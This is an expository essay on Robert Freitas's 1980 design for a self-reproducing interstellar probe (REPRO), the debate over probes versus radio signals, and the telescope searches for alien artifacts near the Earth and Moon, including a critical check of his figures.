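# Robert Freitas on self-reproducing interstellar probes and the search for alien artifacts

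## Why Freitas proposed probes instead of radio signals

Robert A. Freitas Jr. thought that a civilization far ahead of ours would be more likely to send objects than radio signals. Few others in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which was in practice a search for radio signals, shared this opinion. It led him to publish the first detailed engineering estimate of a self-reproducing interstellar probe in 1980. Such a probe, which nobody has built, would fly to another star, build copies of itself from material found there, and send those copies on to further stars. At about the same time, Freitas began photographing the space near the Earth and Moon in case an alien probe was already there.

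He came to the subject from outside astronomy. The biographical note printed with Freitas's *The Cereal Box Syndrome* (1981) lists a degree in physics and psychology, a law degree, and work as a science writer and editor. His main publications on probes fall within six years:

- Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, compared radio and spacecraft as ways of sending information (March).
- Freitas and the astronomer Francisco Valdes reported their first telescope search for artifacts in the journal *Icarus* (June 1980).
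- Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, set out the design that he named REPRO (July).
- Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, asked when copying is worth the trouble (November).
- Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited the results of a NASA summer study that included a self-replicating lunar factory.
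- Freitas (1983), in *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, answered fourteen objections to probes. Companion papers that year dealt with the Fermi paradox and with where to look for artifacts, and Valdes and Freitas reported a second telescope search.
- Freitas and Valdes (1985), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)*, drew the argument and the searches together.

### A machine that copies itself

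The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the late 1940s that a machine can, in principle, reproduce. A machine that builds another needs a plan of it, so a machine that builds itself would seem to need a plan that contains the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution, as *From Idea to Reality* describes it, has three units and an information tape. A building unit (A) reads a coded description of any machine and constructs that machine, a copying unit (B) duplicates the tape, and a control unit (C) coordinates the two.

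φ(X) is the description of a machine X. Given φ(X), the system A+B+C produces X and a second copy of φ(X). If X is A+B+C itself, the output is another A+B+C with its own copy of φ(A+B+C), and this offspring can repeat the process. There is no infinite regress because the tape holding the description doesn't need to describe itself. A follows the tape as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it.

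Von Neumann worked out a version of the self-reproducing machine on a grid of squares. Freitas summarized it as a box of 80 by 400 cells with a tail of coded instructions 150,000 squares long. In a more physical version, the machine assembles its offspring from a stockroom of finished parts. A probe at another star would have no stockroom and would have to make every part from rock, ice and gas. Von Neumann's proof shows that self-copying is not contradictory. The mass of such a machine and the time it would need to copy itself are engineering questions.

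### Bracewell's messenger and Project Daedalus

The idea of sending a machine instead of a signal came from the Stanford radio scientist Ronald Bracewell. His *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960) assumes that the nearest advanced society is about 100 light-years away, with roughly a thousand likely stars within that distance. To signal them all by radio, the society would have to keep a thousand powerful transmitters running for ages, and for nearly all of the Earth's history nobody here could have received the signals. Bracewell thought it would do better to put a modest, star-powered probe into orbit around each star. The probe would listen for radio transmissions and repeat them back, so that people heard echoes delayed by seconds or minutes. If they repeated the echo in turn, the probe would register the contact and begin its message.

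The scheme suits only a certain density of civilizations. By Bracewell's figures, if the Galaxy has ten million advanced societies, the nearest is 100 light-years away and each lasts about five million years, which is ample time for exploration. If there are only a thousand, the nearest is 2,000 light-years away and the average lifetime is 500 years, too short for traffic between stars.

Unlike Bracewell, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed a vehicle. They began their study, Project Daedalus, in 1973 and published it in 1978 after more than 10,000 hours of work. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, describes the result as a two-stage rocket of 54,000 tons, including 50,000 tons of fuel. The fuel is frozen pellets of deuterium and helium-3, which the engine ignites in a rapid series of small fusion explosions. The helium-3 would have to come from Jupiter's atmosphere. The engines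 burn for 3.8 years and bring the craft to about 12 percent of the speed of light. It reaches Barnard's Star, six light-years away, after about fifty years, releases up to 18 smaller probes, and flies past because it carries no fuel for stopping. Daedalus was a paper study, but it included worked-out masses for a starship, and Freitas based his own design on them.

### Who thought of replicating probes first

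The idea of a self-reproducing probe predates Freitas. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit Michael Arbib with proposing it first in the scientific literature. In 1974, Arbib imagined machines that would build themselves from interstellar gas, reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance, and so spread outward in a sphere of constant density. He also asked what would happen if they mutated. People often call such craft von Neumann probes, but Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever connected self-copying machines with star travel.

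Two popular books followed, by Nigel Calder in 1978 and Chris Boyce in 1979. Boyce described a probe with human-level intelligence that would mine asteroids, build several copies of itself, including the rocket engines, and then begin exploring. According to Darling's *von Neumann probe*, Boyce acknowledged getting the idea from Arbib. In July 1980 Freitas credited Calder and Boyce but not Arbib's chapter, an omission corrected in the 2004 book. The physicist Frank Tipler, who is often credited with the idea, took it up later.

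Freitas added quantities to the idea, giving a mass for each subsystem, an inventory of chemical elements, a power budget and a timetable. Freitas himself, with Merkle, claims that this was the first quantitative design, but nothing in Darling's separate account of the idea's origin conflicts with that claim.

### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

If star travel is feasible, the absence of alien visitors needs explaining. At lunch in Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) collects the recollections of his three companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. York remembered Fermi concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. Robert Gray points out in Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox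 Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* that none of these explanations rules out the existence of aliens.

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astronomer Michael Hart started from what he called Fact A, that there are no beings from space on Earth now. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, with colonies sending out new ships, would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. Both times are far shorter than the Galaxy's age of some ten billion years. Hart argued that alien motives, such as a taste for contemplation, could explain Fact A only if they held for every civilization at every period of its history. He concluded that we are probably alone in the Galaxy and that an extensive radio search is probably a waste of money. His argument is the core of what people now call the Fermi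 paradox. Freitas agreed that interstellar travel is feasible, but he denied that anyone knew the Solar System to be empty.

### What radio and probes cost in energy

The usual objection to probes was that they take far too much energy. Freitas replied in March 1980 by comparing what probes and radio signals could achieve at the limits of physics. Following the radio astronomer Frank Drake, he assumed that surviving societies economize, and he compared how many bits per second each method could deliver for each joule.

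For radio, Freitas used Claude Shannon's formula, by which a channel of bandwidth Δν carries at most Δν log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Setting the bandwidth to its largest value, the carrier frequency ν, and dividing by the energy of one photon, hν (h is Planck's constant), gives log₂(1 + S/N)/h. For a probe, he treated its entire mass-energy, mc², as a store of energy levels spaced as closely as the uncertainty principle allows, which can deliver mc²/h bits per second. Dividing by the probe's total energy at speed V gives √(1 − V²/c²)/h.

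At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, radio scores 1/h, where h is Planck's constant, and a probe traveling at a tenth of light speed scores 0.995/h. At a ratio of 1,000, radio is about ten times better. Freitas judged that advanced civilizations would find the two indistinguishable on energy. That equivalence requires a probe in which every gram serves as memory at the quantum limit, and it ignores how fast the message travels.

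In 1983 Freitas added the probe's speed, V, to the measure, which made radio's advantage (2c/V) log₂(1 + S/N)/√(1 − V²/c²). At S/N = 1, the advantage is smallest, a factor of 4, for a probe at 71 percent of light speed. Freitas called that slight, but the probes in his practical examples fly at a tenth of light speed, where the formula gives radio an advantage of 20, or 200 when S/N is 1,000. His defence was that microwaves have an advantage of 9,000 over visible light on this measure, yet some SETI researchers still took visible light seriously.

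His more concrete comparison, which Freitas and Valdes repeated in 1985, sets a radio beacon of one gigawatt, run for a million years, against a million 100-kilogram probes launched one a year at a tenth of light speed. The arithmetic is short:

- Beacon: 10⁹ watts × 3.16×10¹³ seconds ≈ 3×10²² joules.
- Probes: ½ × 100 kg × (3×10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5×10¹⁶ joules each, or 4.5×10²² joules for the fleet.

The two energy totals are therefore close, although Freitas elsewhere put the beacon's at "almost" 10²³ joules, about three times what his own numbers give. They are close because the comparison pairs each year of broadcasting with one probe. If a society stopped broadcasting after ten thousand years, its beacon would use a hundredth as much energy, while a million probes would still need the same amount.

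The fleet's total also counts only the kinetic energy of the probes in flight. It leaves out engine losses and the braking a probe needs to wait in orbit. Freitas and Valdes calculate that a fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of one-eighth of light speed must start with 5.0 times its final mass to reach a tenth of light speed and then stop. A 100-kilogram probe therefore needs 400 kilograms of propellant, and the energy in that exhaust is about 2.8×10¹⁷ joules, six times the figure in the comparison. The fleet then needs around nine times as much energy as the beacon, still without counting waste heat or any tank and engine mass beyond the 100 kilograms.

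If probes reproduce themselves, the senders need to supply energy for only one launch, because the descendants would collect their own energy where they land. Freitas and Valdes estimated that sending a single replicating probe with a 100-ton payload would take 10²⁰ joules, or 30 gigawatts for a century. This is again roughly the kinetic energy of the payload alone, and the starship in Freitas's 1980 design is far heavier.

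Freitas had another reply, which makes much of this accounting irrelevant. In the March 1980 paper he used the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, on which a Type II civilization uses the full power of its star, about 10²⁶ watts. Humanity's entire power output in 1980, about 10¹³ watts, would take roughly 140 years to supply the fleet's 4.5×10²² joules. A Type II civilization could supply them in less than a thousandth of a second. This is a good answer to the charge of extravagance, but it also weakens one of Freitas's own complaints, that a beacon nobody hears wastes energy, because a gigawatt would be negligible to such a civilization.

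### Time and usefulness

A radio signal reaches any star in a tenth of the time a probe needs at a tenth of light speed. Freitas and Valdes argued for comparing the time until the mission succeeds, which they put at 100 to 1,000 years for a probe and possibly forever for a signal if no one is listening. Their range for probes is too short for the fleet they describe, which would visit a million stars. Hart places the 100 nearest stars within 20 light-years. At that density, a million stars fill a sphere about 430 light-years in radius, and the farthest probes would fly for 4,300 years. In that time, a radio sender could exchange five questions and answers with a civilization at the same distance, if that civilization was listening from the start.

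The case for probes is much stronger if nobody is listening yet. A probe could wait for a civilization to appear and then converse with it in seconds, whereas a radio exchange between stars would take centuries. It could also find life that lacks radio or intelligence, and send home a description of a system even if it found no life there. If a beacon gets no reply after a million years, its owners learn very little, since the silence could have many causes.

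A probe that waits must be durable. Freitas took the Daedalus team's assumption of 99.99 percent reliability over 50 years and calculated an 81.9 percent chance of survival after 100,000 years. The same method gives about 14 percent after a million years. It assumes that an old probe is no more likely to fail than a new one. Freitas relied on self-repair to improve the odds.

He also gave a military reason. A beacon reveals its owners' position to anyone who hears it, whereas a probe can make contact without revealing its origin and can report home through relays in empty systems. This may be true, but the argument applies only to civilizations that fear being found, and in the same March 1980 paper Freitas advised SETI researchers to assume as little as possible about alien motives.

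### The radio searchers' reply

Some radio scientists dismissed the idea of interstellar travel altogether. Freitas (1983), in *Debunking the Myths of Interstellar Probes*, quotes the physicist Edward Purcell's remark that talk of travelling around the universe "belongs back where it came from, on the cereal box." John Wolfe (1985), of NASA's Ames Research Center, accepted in *On the Question of Interstellar Travel* that a civilization might send robot probes to a few neighbouring stars. He doubted that any would send them all over the Galaxy, because of the cost, the risk and the slow return of data. He asked why anyone would "bother with slow, expensive interstellar probes" when radio carries information cheaply at the speed of light.

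Most of Wolfe's alarming figures are for missions unlike a small, one-way probe. He calculated that a crewed return flight to Alpha Centauri at 70 percent of light speed would use as much energy as 300,000 years of American electricity. He also estimated that a ship with a face 100 metres square, making a 20-light-year round trip at 20 percent of light speed, might hit a particle as large as 100 grams, with the energy of a 40-kiloton bomb. A probe with a face of one square metre, going one way, would sweep out a twenty-thousandth of the volume, so it would be much less likely to meet such an object. It would still meet dust, however, and a 100-kilogram craft has little mass to spare for a shield. By Wolfe's numbers, a one-microgram grain hits with the energy of roughly 100 grams of TNT at a tenth of light speed.

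Drake (1985) made the energy argument more carefully, though he aimed it at colonization. He estimated that a kilogram moving at a tenth of light speed has about 4×10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, in line with Freitas's figure, and that carrying the fuel to stop multiplies the total energy by about ten. A minimal colonizing mission without braking would take 8×10²¹ joules, a hundred times the yearly energy production of the United States. At his figure per kilogram, that corresponds to a ship of about 20,000 tons. Drake allowed that civilizations might still send scientific missions despite the energy required. Freitas had complained in 1981 that critics confused interstellar travel with interstellar probes, and Wolfe's and Drake's figures lend that complaint some support. However, the extra energy Drake included for braking counts against the million-probe comparison as much as against colony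 ships.

The radio side had the stronger case on simplicity. Freitas himself conceded that a young civilization would choose radio, which needs little more than a wire dish and a few volts. He and Valdes argued, reasonably, that simplicity is little advantage if a method is likely to fail. They also argued that rockets are centuries older than radio, but this is weak support because those early rockets could not leave the Earth. Bernard Oliver, another radio searcher, objected that probes also need radio dishes at home. In Freitas's account, Oliver estimated that receiving reports from a thousand probes spread over 80 light-years would require more than a thousand 100-metre dishes. Bracewell told Freitas that one dish, turned to each probe in sequence, would be enough.

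Wolfe's remaining argument was that civilizations already in radio contact have no reason to explore. That may be true, but it does not apply to a civilization that has not yet found any others, as is the case for every civilization at first.

In the March 1980 paper, Freitas estimated that the world had spent about a million dollars and 100,000 observing hours looking for radio beacons, and essentially nothing looking for objects. He proposed dividing future money and effort about equally between the two, starting with the cheapest searches. The first search on his list would use a small telescope to examine orbits near the Earth and Moon, at a cost of between ten and 100,000 dollars. The search he and Valdes carried out cost about 300 dollars.

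## The 1980 design for a probe that builds its own copy

In July 1980 Freitas estimated that his self-reproducing probe, REPRO, would weigh 10.7 million tons when fuelled and take about a thousand years to produce one copy. He offered the design as a demonstration of plausibility, "not a set of blueprints", and took most of its numbers from machines other engineers had built or proposed.

### The voyage

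Freitas started from the payload. To make room for the reproductive equipment he doubled the payload of Daedalus to about 1,000 tons, which doubled the fuelled ship to 107,000 tons. Unlike Daedalus, REPRO has to stop at its target, so the doubled Daedalus serves only as a brake. To bring it up to cruising speed, he added a far larger stage, keeping Daedalus's ratio of about 100 tons at launch for each ton of payload. The total is 1.07×10¹⁰ kg, as much as 200 Daedalus ships, and all but 560,000 tons of it is fuel. (Freitas and Merkle later gave the dry mass as 107,000 tons, but that figure matches the two braking stages with their fuel.)

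The builders assemble and fuel the first REPRO in orbit around Jupiter. Its large stage burns for four years and reaches about 12 percent of the speed of light. After coasting towards Barnard's Star for 43 years, REPRO drops the empty stage, turns around and fires its other two stages for about four years to slow down.

REPRO's stated cruising speed is slightly too high. Daedalus drops an empty stage partway through its acceleration, whereas REPRO's large stage carries its whole structure until the acceleration ends. With the exhaust speed that Daedalus's masses imply, about 3.5 percent of light speed, the rocket equation gives REPRO a cruising speed nearer 10 percent. The voyage would then last about a decade longer, which is little compared with the thousand years that follow.

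On arrival, REPRO needs a giant planet for fuel and a moon for metals. It enters orbit around a moon about 100 km across and lowers SEED, a 443-ton package, to the surface. The second stage's 412-megawatt power supply and the surviving repair robots go down with it. Gravity there is only 0.7% of Earth's, so a 10-kilowatt engine can make the descent in eight hours. Meanwhile, smaller probes explore the rest of the system.

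### From SEED to FACTORY

For the first 500 years SEED builds more machinery like itself, until it has become FACTORY, an industrial complex of 346,000 tons. FACTORY then spends 500 years building one REPRO. Thirteen kinds of robot share the work:

| Robot | Function | Tons in SEED | Tons in FACTORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | Find and dig ore | 4.8 | 2,570 |
| Chemists | Refine ore into elements and make reagents | 111 | 59,100 |
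| Metallurgists | Make alloys, plastics and semiconductor materials | 1 | 59 |
| Fabricators | Turn materials into parts | 82.5 | 27 |
| Assemblers | Join parts into modules and ships | 82.5 | 27 |
| Computers | Direct the work and store the plans | 64 | 7,610 |
| Warehousers | Store materials, parts and frozen fuel | 5 | 1,040 |
| Crawlers | Haul loads across the surface | 3.5 | 292 |
| Aerostats | Extract fuel from the planet's atmosphere | 54 | 101,000 |
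| Tankers | Carry fuel from the planet to the moon | none | 71,600 |
| Wardens | Maintain and repair the other robots | reused from the ship | 39,100 |
| Verifiers | Test samples of the other robots' output | none | 391 |
| Power Plants | Supply electricity | reused from the ship | 550 |

The web copy of the paper gives the mass of FACTORY's computers as 7.61×10⁷ kg, but the correct figure is 7.61×10⁶ kg. Only that value fits both Freitas's ratio of 22 kg of computer per ton of machinery and the total of his column. The remaining 63,000 tons of FACTORY are a reserve.

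FACTORY digs and refines 3,860 kg of rock every second, or 6×10¹³ kg in 500 years, which is about 108,000 tons for each ton of finished ship. The Miners' pit is 20 metres deep and reaches at least 20 km from the base. Two-thirds of the digging is for molybdenum, because REPRO contains 64,000 tons of it and the rock holds only 1.6 parts per million. Freitas considered making the rare elements from common ones in fusion reactors, but the power supply would have weighed nearly seven times as much as FACTORY.

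Like Daedalus, REPRO burns deuterium and helium-3, and helium-3 makes up only 27 parts per million of the planet's atmosphere. An Aerostat floats there like a hot-air balloon, heated by a small reactor, and takes in 680 kg of gas per second. About once a week, its ferry lifts 16.8 tons of fuel into low orbit and transfers it to a Tanker. The fleet of 100 Tankers delivers 358 tons to the moon about every six days. On average, 21 Aerostats are at work, but Freitas gave each a life of 19 years, so FACTORY has to build 560 of them.

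SEED also carries six memory stores, which Freitas called Caches, each holding the full plans for REPRO, SEED and FACTORY. He allowed 10,000 bits for every kilogram of machinery, which comes to 9×10¹² bits, or about 1.1 terabytes. With 1980 magnetic storage, the six stores weigh 54 tons. A modern memory card weighing less than a gram can hold as much, though it would need protection to last for centuries.

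Three of the stores stay near FACTORY, and crawlers bury the other three in separate vaults on the opposite side of the moon, where no accident at the base can reach them. When the computers need part of the plans, they read two of the nearby stores, picked at random, and check the third if those two disagree. Before a new REPRO leaves, the computers compare at least three of the old stores and copy the plans onto six blank ones. As in von Neumann's scheme, no store needs a description of its own contents, only instructions for copying them.

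### The growth calculation

Because SEED builds more of itself, its mass grows exponentially:

M(t) = M_s·exp(Xt)

M_s is SEED's starting mass, and X is the mass of new machinery that each kilogram of existing machinery makes per year.

To find X, Freitas considered what FACTORY could produce if it went on copying itself instead of building a ship. In 500 years it can build 5.60×10⁸ kg of ship. Each kilogram of ship takes about 110,000 kg of ore, but a kilogram of FACTORY takes only 26,800 kg. The same digging would therefore yield 4.1 times as much FACTORY, about 2.3×10⁹ kg, which is 6.6 times FACTORY's own mass. FACTORY's mass itself depends on X, so he solved the two equations together and got Xt = 6.66 for the 500 years. The rest follows:

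- Final mass: exp(6.66) ≈ 781, and 443 tons × 781 ≈ 346,000 tons.
- Growth rate: 6.66 ÷ 500 years = 0.0133, or 1.3 percent a year.
- Doubling time: 0.693 ÷ 0.0133 ≈ 52 years.

Freitas and Merkle give a doubling time of 53.7 years, probably because they started from the rounded rate of 1.3 percent.

The same factor of 781 explains why SEED doesn't start building a REPRO at once. FACTORY needs 500 years to build one, and SEED, with 1/781 of the machinery, would need about 390,000 years. Further growth would speed up production even more. After 1,000 years of growth, FACTORY could build three REPROs every two years, and after 1,500 years it would use up the entire moon in 33 years. A FACTORY that didn't grow any further could launch nine REPROs if it lasted 5,000 years.

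### How far the assumptions hold

The least convincing number is the allowance for wear. Freitas took the Daedalus team's figure for repair shops and spare parts, 20 tons for a 450-ton payload over 50 years, and applied the same rate to FACTORY. At that rate, machinery would last more than 1,100 years on average. Yet in estimating the life of an Aerostat, he noted that industrial plant generally has a maximum working life of 30 years. SEED makes only 1.3 percent of its own mass each year, so if its machines lasted less than 75 years on average, replacing them would take all its output and it would never grow. Recycling would help, since scrap metal doesn't have to be mined.

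Another assumption errs in the opposite direction. Freitas had no parts list for SEED or FACTORY, so he gave them the same mix of elements as the materials the United States consumed from 1972 to 1976. He removed some irrelevant items, such as carbon black for tyres, but kept the lead, much of which went into petrol and car batteries. Lead is only 0.34 percent of FACTORY's mass, but it is so rare in the moon's rock that, by his tables, it accounts for about 84 percent of the ore FACTORY needs to copy itself. Without lead, and if ore were the only limit, SEED would grow about six times faster, at some 8 percent a year. It could then keep growing even if its machines lasted only 12 or 13 years. The estimate of 500 years for the growth stage could therefore be much too low or much too high.

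The ship's own parts list is more reliable, because nearly all the molybdenum, which accounts for most of the mining, is in components that the Daedalus team had specified. About 55 percent of the ship's dry mass had no specified material, and for that Freitas again used American consumption, adjusted towards aerospace and electronics. The scaling is weaker. He assumed that the trend in component masses from Daedalus's small stage to its large one would continue to a stage a hundred times heavier, and he made only a quick check of the engine chamber and the fuel tanks with their refrigeration.

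He also assumed that technology would improve about tenfold. His Chemists process ten times as much ore per kilogram of equipment as an aluminium refinery in a NASA space-settlement study. Without that gain, they would weigh 591,000 tons, more than all of FACTORY. His fusion power plants produce 10,000 watts per kilogram, although nobody had built a working fusion power plant.

The assumption about labour has little effect on the mass of FACTORY. Freitas replaced each human worker with a one-ton robot that processes 50 tons of material a year, so 22 Fabricators and 22 Assemblers make all the heavy parts of a 560,000-ton starship. That rate comes from bulk industry on Earth and is surely too high for fusion engines, but a hundredfold error would add only about 4,400 tons of robots, or 1.3 percent of FACTORY's mass.

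Electronics are harder to make. Freitas expected a worker, or a robot replacing one, to make about 32 kg of microchips a year. SEED has to produce 11,000 tons of computers, counting spares. At that rate it would need 709 tons of electronics Fabricators from the start, which is more than its entire mass. Freitas instead started with a much smaller group and had half of them spend 267 years multiplying before switching to electronics. This is why SEED carries more Fabricators than FACTORY ends up with.

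These figures leave open whether anyone could program the computers to do their job. In 1980 this was the largest gap in the design, because every other subsystem depends on the computers. They must choose the moon, find ore, schedule thousands of robots, diagnose faults and respond to the unexpected for a thousand years without help. Freitas judged this task at least ten times more complex than running Daedalus and assumed that computers would be ten times better. He therefore estimated their mass by keeping Daedalus's ratio of computer mass to payload.

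### Cost and ethics

Freitas used estimates by R. C. Parkinson of the Daedalus team to put the cost of Daedalus at about a trillion dollars and that of REPRO at about a hundred trillion. REPRO is worth the money only if it and its descendants report on at least a hundred times as many planetary systems as Daedalus. A patient civilization could spend far less by landing a single SEED on a moon in its own system. This would test the design and produce the first starship for the price of the SEED, but the civilization would wait a thousand years and lose some of the moon.

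Freitas asked whether a probe may take matter from a system that belongs to someone else, and whether an intelligent species owns its sun and planets. He also asked whether it matters how intelligent or technologically advanced the inhabitants are, and whether REPRO should follow built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He left these questions open, but estimated that one copy would take a negligible share of a system's resources, since a giant planet holds fuel for about 10¹³ REPROs and a 100-km moon has material for some 40,000. Even so, he expected humans to resent a probe that reproduced on a moon of Jupiter without permission, and probably to try to destroy it.

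That reaction would be reasonable, since the loss is negligible only if FACTORY stops. By Freitas's figures, a FACTORY that grew for 1,500 years would consume the moon within decades, and the inhabitants could not know which instructions it carried.

### Smaller and simpler replicators

The 1980 NASA summer study began that June and left out the hardest part of REPRO, the interstellar flight. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon that would grow and replicate using local rock and established processing methods. People on Earth could control and reprogram it, so it would not need a computer that could run unaided for a thousand years, and each new factory could be better than the last.

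The study's central problem was closure, its members' term for whether a factory can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. Reproduction would be easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot, so a replicator is less impressive the more of it arrives ready-made. Freitas and Merkle regard REPRO, with its inventory of 84 elements, as the first published worked example of closure for materials, but it doesn't establish closure for parts or assembly techniques.

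In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) deliberately gave up full closure. Their probe weighs less than 100 kg, not counting the parts it carries for its offspring, and copies about 70 percent of its equipment using asteroid material. A robotic arm collects metal powder, which the probe mixes with a binder, prints into shape and bakes solid. Microchips, sensors, lasers, cables and solar cells come from Earth. Bringing these parts avoids REPRO's electronics problem and the search for rare elements. Controllers on Earth also take over some of the navigation.

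The drawbacks are that the probe cannot leave the Solar System, because it runs on sunlight, and that replication stops when the imported parts run out. Counting launch costs alone, Borgue and Hein found that it becomes cheaper than ordinary probes after about 17 replications, or after four if it could copy 90 percent of itself. In 2020 they considered artificial intelligence the main obstacle to anything larger, but AI has advanced a great deal since. They also complained that designs like REPRO lack a concrete architecture. This is fair if they meant drawings and interfaces, although Freitas did give masses and power needs for his subsystems.

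*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) kept the goal of full closure but simplified the machine. Electrochemical processing would combine much of the work of Chemists and Metallurgists, 3D printing would do the same for Fabricators and Assemblers, and making parts only when needed would eliminate the Warehousers. Ellery proposed replacing the 84 elements with a short list of materials based mainly on iron, aluminium, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, silica and silicone. Freitas had already suggested that a REPRO made of more common elements could be at least ten times lighter or quicker to copy. Ellery would also replace microchips with vacuum tubes, which are bulky but need few materials and no ultra-clean factory.

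A sail pushed by a beam of light or microwaves would save the most mass. It carries no propellant, so FACTORY would not need Aerostats and Tankers, which make up 61 percent of its itemized mass. But the probe would have to build a beam transmitter at each star to launch its copies.

Avoiding helium-3 may be more important than Freitas realized. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) returned to a fusion ship like Daedalus and assumed that a 100-ton mining balloon collects one ton of helium-3 a year. Freitas's figures imply about 570 tons a year for each Aerostat, though he and Ellery cite the same Daedalus study by Parkinson. At Ellery's rate, REPRO would need about 12,000 Aerostats operating at a time instead of 21. Replacing them every 19 years would take more than 300,000 machines in all, with a combined mass about 90 times that of FACTORY.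 The two rates can't both be right for machines of similar size, and if the lower one is correct, the 1980 FACTORY is far too small.

The 2025 design starts with a 10-ton seed on the Moon and replaces Freitas's fusion power plants with fission reactors that run on lunar thorium. Ellery assumes that each factory makes two more every six months, whereas REPRO's SEED needs 52 years to double once. At Ellery's rate, the number of factories triples with each generation and reaches 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, after 13 generations, which take six and a half years.

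Refining would not rule out such speed. The aluminium refinery on which Freitas based his Chemists, a 4,750-ton plant producing 1.74 kg of metal per second, makes its own weight in aluminium in about 32 days. Turning the metal into working machines is probably slower, and experiments have covered only separate steps of that process. By 2022 Ellery's group had 3D-printed an electric motor, apart from its wound coils, with some assembly by hand. The group had also used a printed motor to move two hinged panels, but had not yet printed a vacuum tube. The 2025 paper also cites 2024 work on extracting silica, alumina and aluminium from simulated lunar soil. It gives no measured time for a complete copying cycle, so the six months remain an assumption.

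## The search for alien artifacts near the Earth and Moon

In 1983, Freitas built on his preference for probes by proposing the Artifact Hypothesis, which telescopes could test. The hypothesis is that a technologically advanced civilization has long been exploring the Galaxy by sending out physical objects. If so, some of those objects should have reached the Solar System. He called looking for them the search for extraterrestrial artifacts (SETA).

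### What a search could find

Freitas (1983), in *If They Are Here, Where Are They?*, sorted artifacts by whether their makers want us to find them. He assumed that a superior technology always achieves its purpose, so we would already have noticed anything built to attract our attention and will never find anything built to hide from us. He concluded that the only objects worth seeking are those whose makers don't care whether we see them. In 1985, Freitas and Valdes allowed one exception, a probe that waits for a species skilled enough to detect it. They expected few of these, because the required skill would have to match humanity's current abilities almost exactly.

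This reasoning allows a search to begin without a theory of alien psychology, but it relies on the builders being infallible over immense periods. A beacon meant for us could have broken down before anyone existed to see it.

Freitas distinguished four kinds of unconcealed artifact:

- **Astroengineering**, such as the dismantling of planets. A civilization that exploited everything would have left no Solar System for humans to evolve in. Smaller oddities, such as Pluto's unusual orbit, have ordinary explanations.
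- **Self-replicating machines.** A probe factory might be less than a kilometre across and finish its work within about a thousand years, so we would be very lucky to catch one operating. Freitas also expected the builders to put factories in uninhabited systems, to avoid disturbing any species they wanted to study.
- **Passive objects**, such as monuments or buried data stores. These cannot avoid danger or repair themselves, and they cannot keep watch.
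- **Active probes**, which observe and report home. To last, they would have to repair themselves.

Freitas judged active probes by far the most likely to be both present and visible. He was therefore looking for a machine that stays in one place and doesn't reproduce, unlike REPRO, the self-reproducing probe he had designed.

Such a probe would want a good view of the planet most likely to produce intelligent life, so it would stay near the Earth. It would also want to last as long as possible with as little machinery as possible. Freitas therefore ruled out the Earth's surface, with its weather and restricted view, the radiation belts, which damage electronics, and the outer planets, where sunlight is too weak. That left five regions with orbits he thought might be stable for a million years or more:

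- high orbits around the Earth, 70,000 to 326,000 km from its centre
- orbits around the Moon
- large orbits around L4 and L5, two points on the Moon's path 60 degrees ahead of it and behind it
- "halo" orbits around L1 and L2, two points on the line through the Earth and Moon, on either side of the Moon
- orbits around the L4 and L5 points of the Sun and Earth.

### The limiting artifact

Freitas considered three tasks the probe would have to perform and estimated from them how small an object a search should be able to detect.

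To recognize intelligent activity on the ground, an alien probe would have to make out details about 10 metres across. A telescope observing at wavelength λ from distance r needs an aperture of about 1.22λr/y to resolve a detail of size y. In visible light, the aperture would have to be about 4 metres from 70,000 km away and about 23 metres from the Moon's distance. Freitas rounded the range to 3–30 metres.

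The probe would also have to survive meteoroids. Freitas estimated the minimum size it would need by combining measurements of how often particles of each mass strike with experiments on how large an impact shatters a block of rock. A rock-like cube struck at V metres per second would need sides of at least L ≈ 10⁻²⁸V⁴τ² metres to survive for τ years. At 22 km per second, this is about 0.2 metres for 100,000 years and 20 metres for a million. An antenna for reporting home could be anything from a centimetre to 30 metres across.

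From these ranges he chose a "limiting artifact" 1 to 10 metres in size, reflecting about a tenth of the light that hits it, as a darkish asteroid does. The choice is reasonable, but the calculations also allow other sizes. Several small craft could do the work of one large telescope. The meteoroid formula applies only to undefended objects. The size it requires grows with the square of the time, so an undefended probe would have to be more than 2 km across to last ten million years. The self-repairing probes that Freitas expected could be much smaller.

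### The photographs of 1979 and 1981–82

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A higher magnitude means a fainter object, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. At the Moon's distance, Freitas's smallest targets would have a magnitude of 18 to 19.

For *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*, Freitas and Valdes (1980) took 90 photographs in August and September 1979 with a 30-inch telescope at Leuschner Observatory in California: 41 around L4, 40 around L5, and nine of a star cluster for calibration. The search could detect objects as faint as magnitude 14. The Sun's pull makes L4 and L5 unstable, but theorists had found large stable orbits around them that are synchronized with the Moon's phases. An object in one of these orbits should be at one of two predictable positions. The observers steered the telescope to follow each predicted position,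 because a fixed or star-tracking telescope would have smeared the object's image and lost one or two magnitudes of sensitivity.

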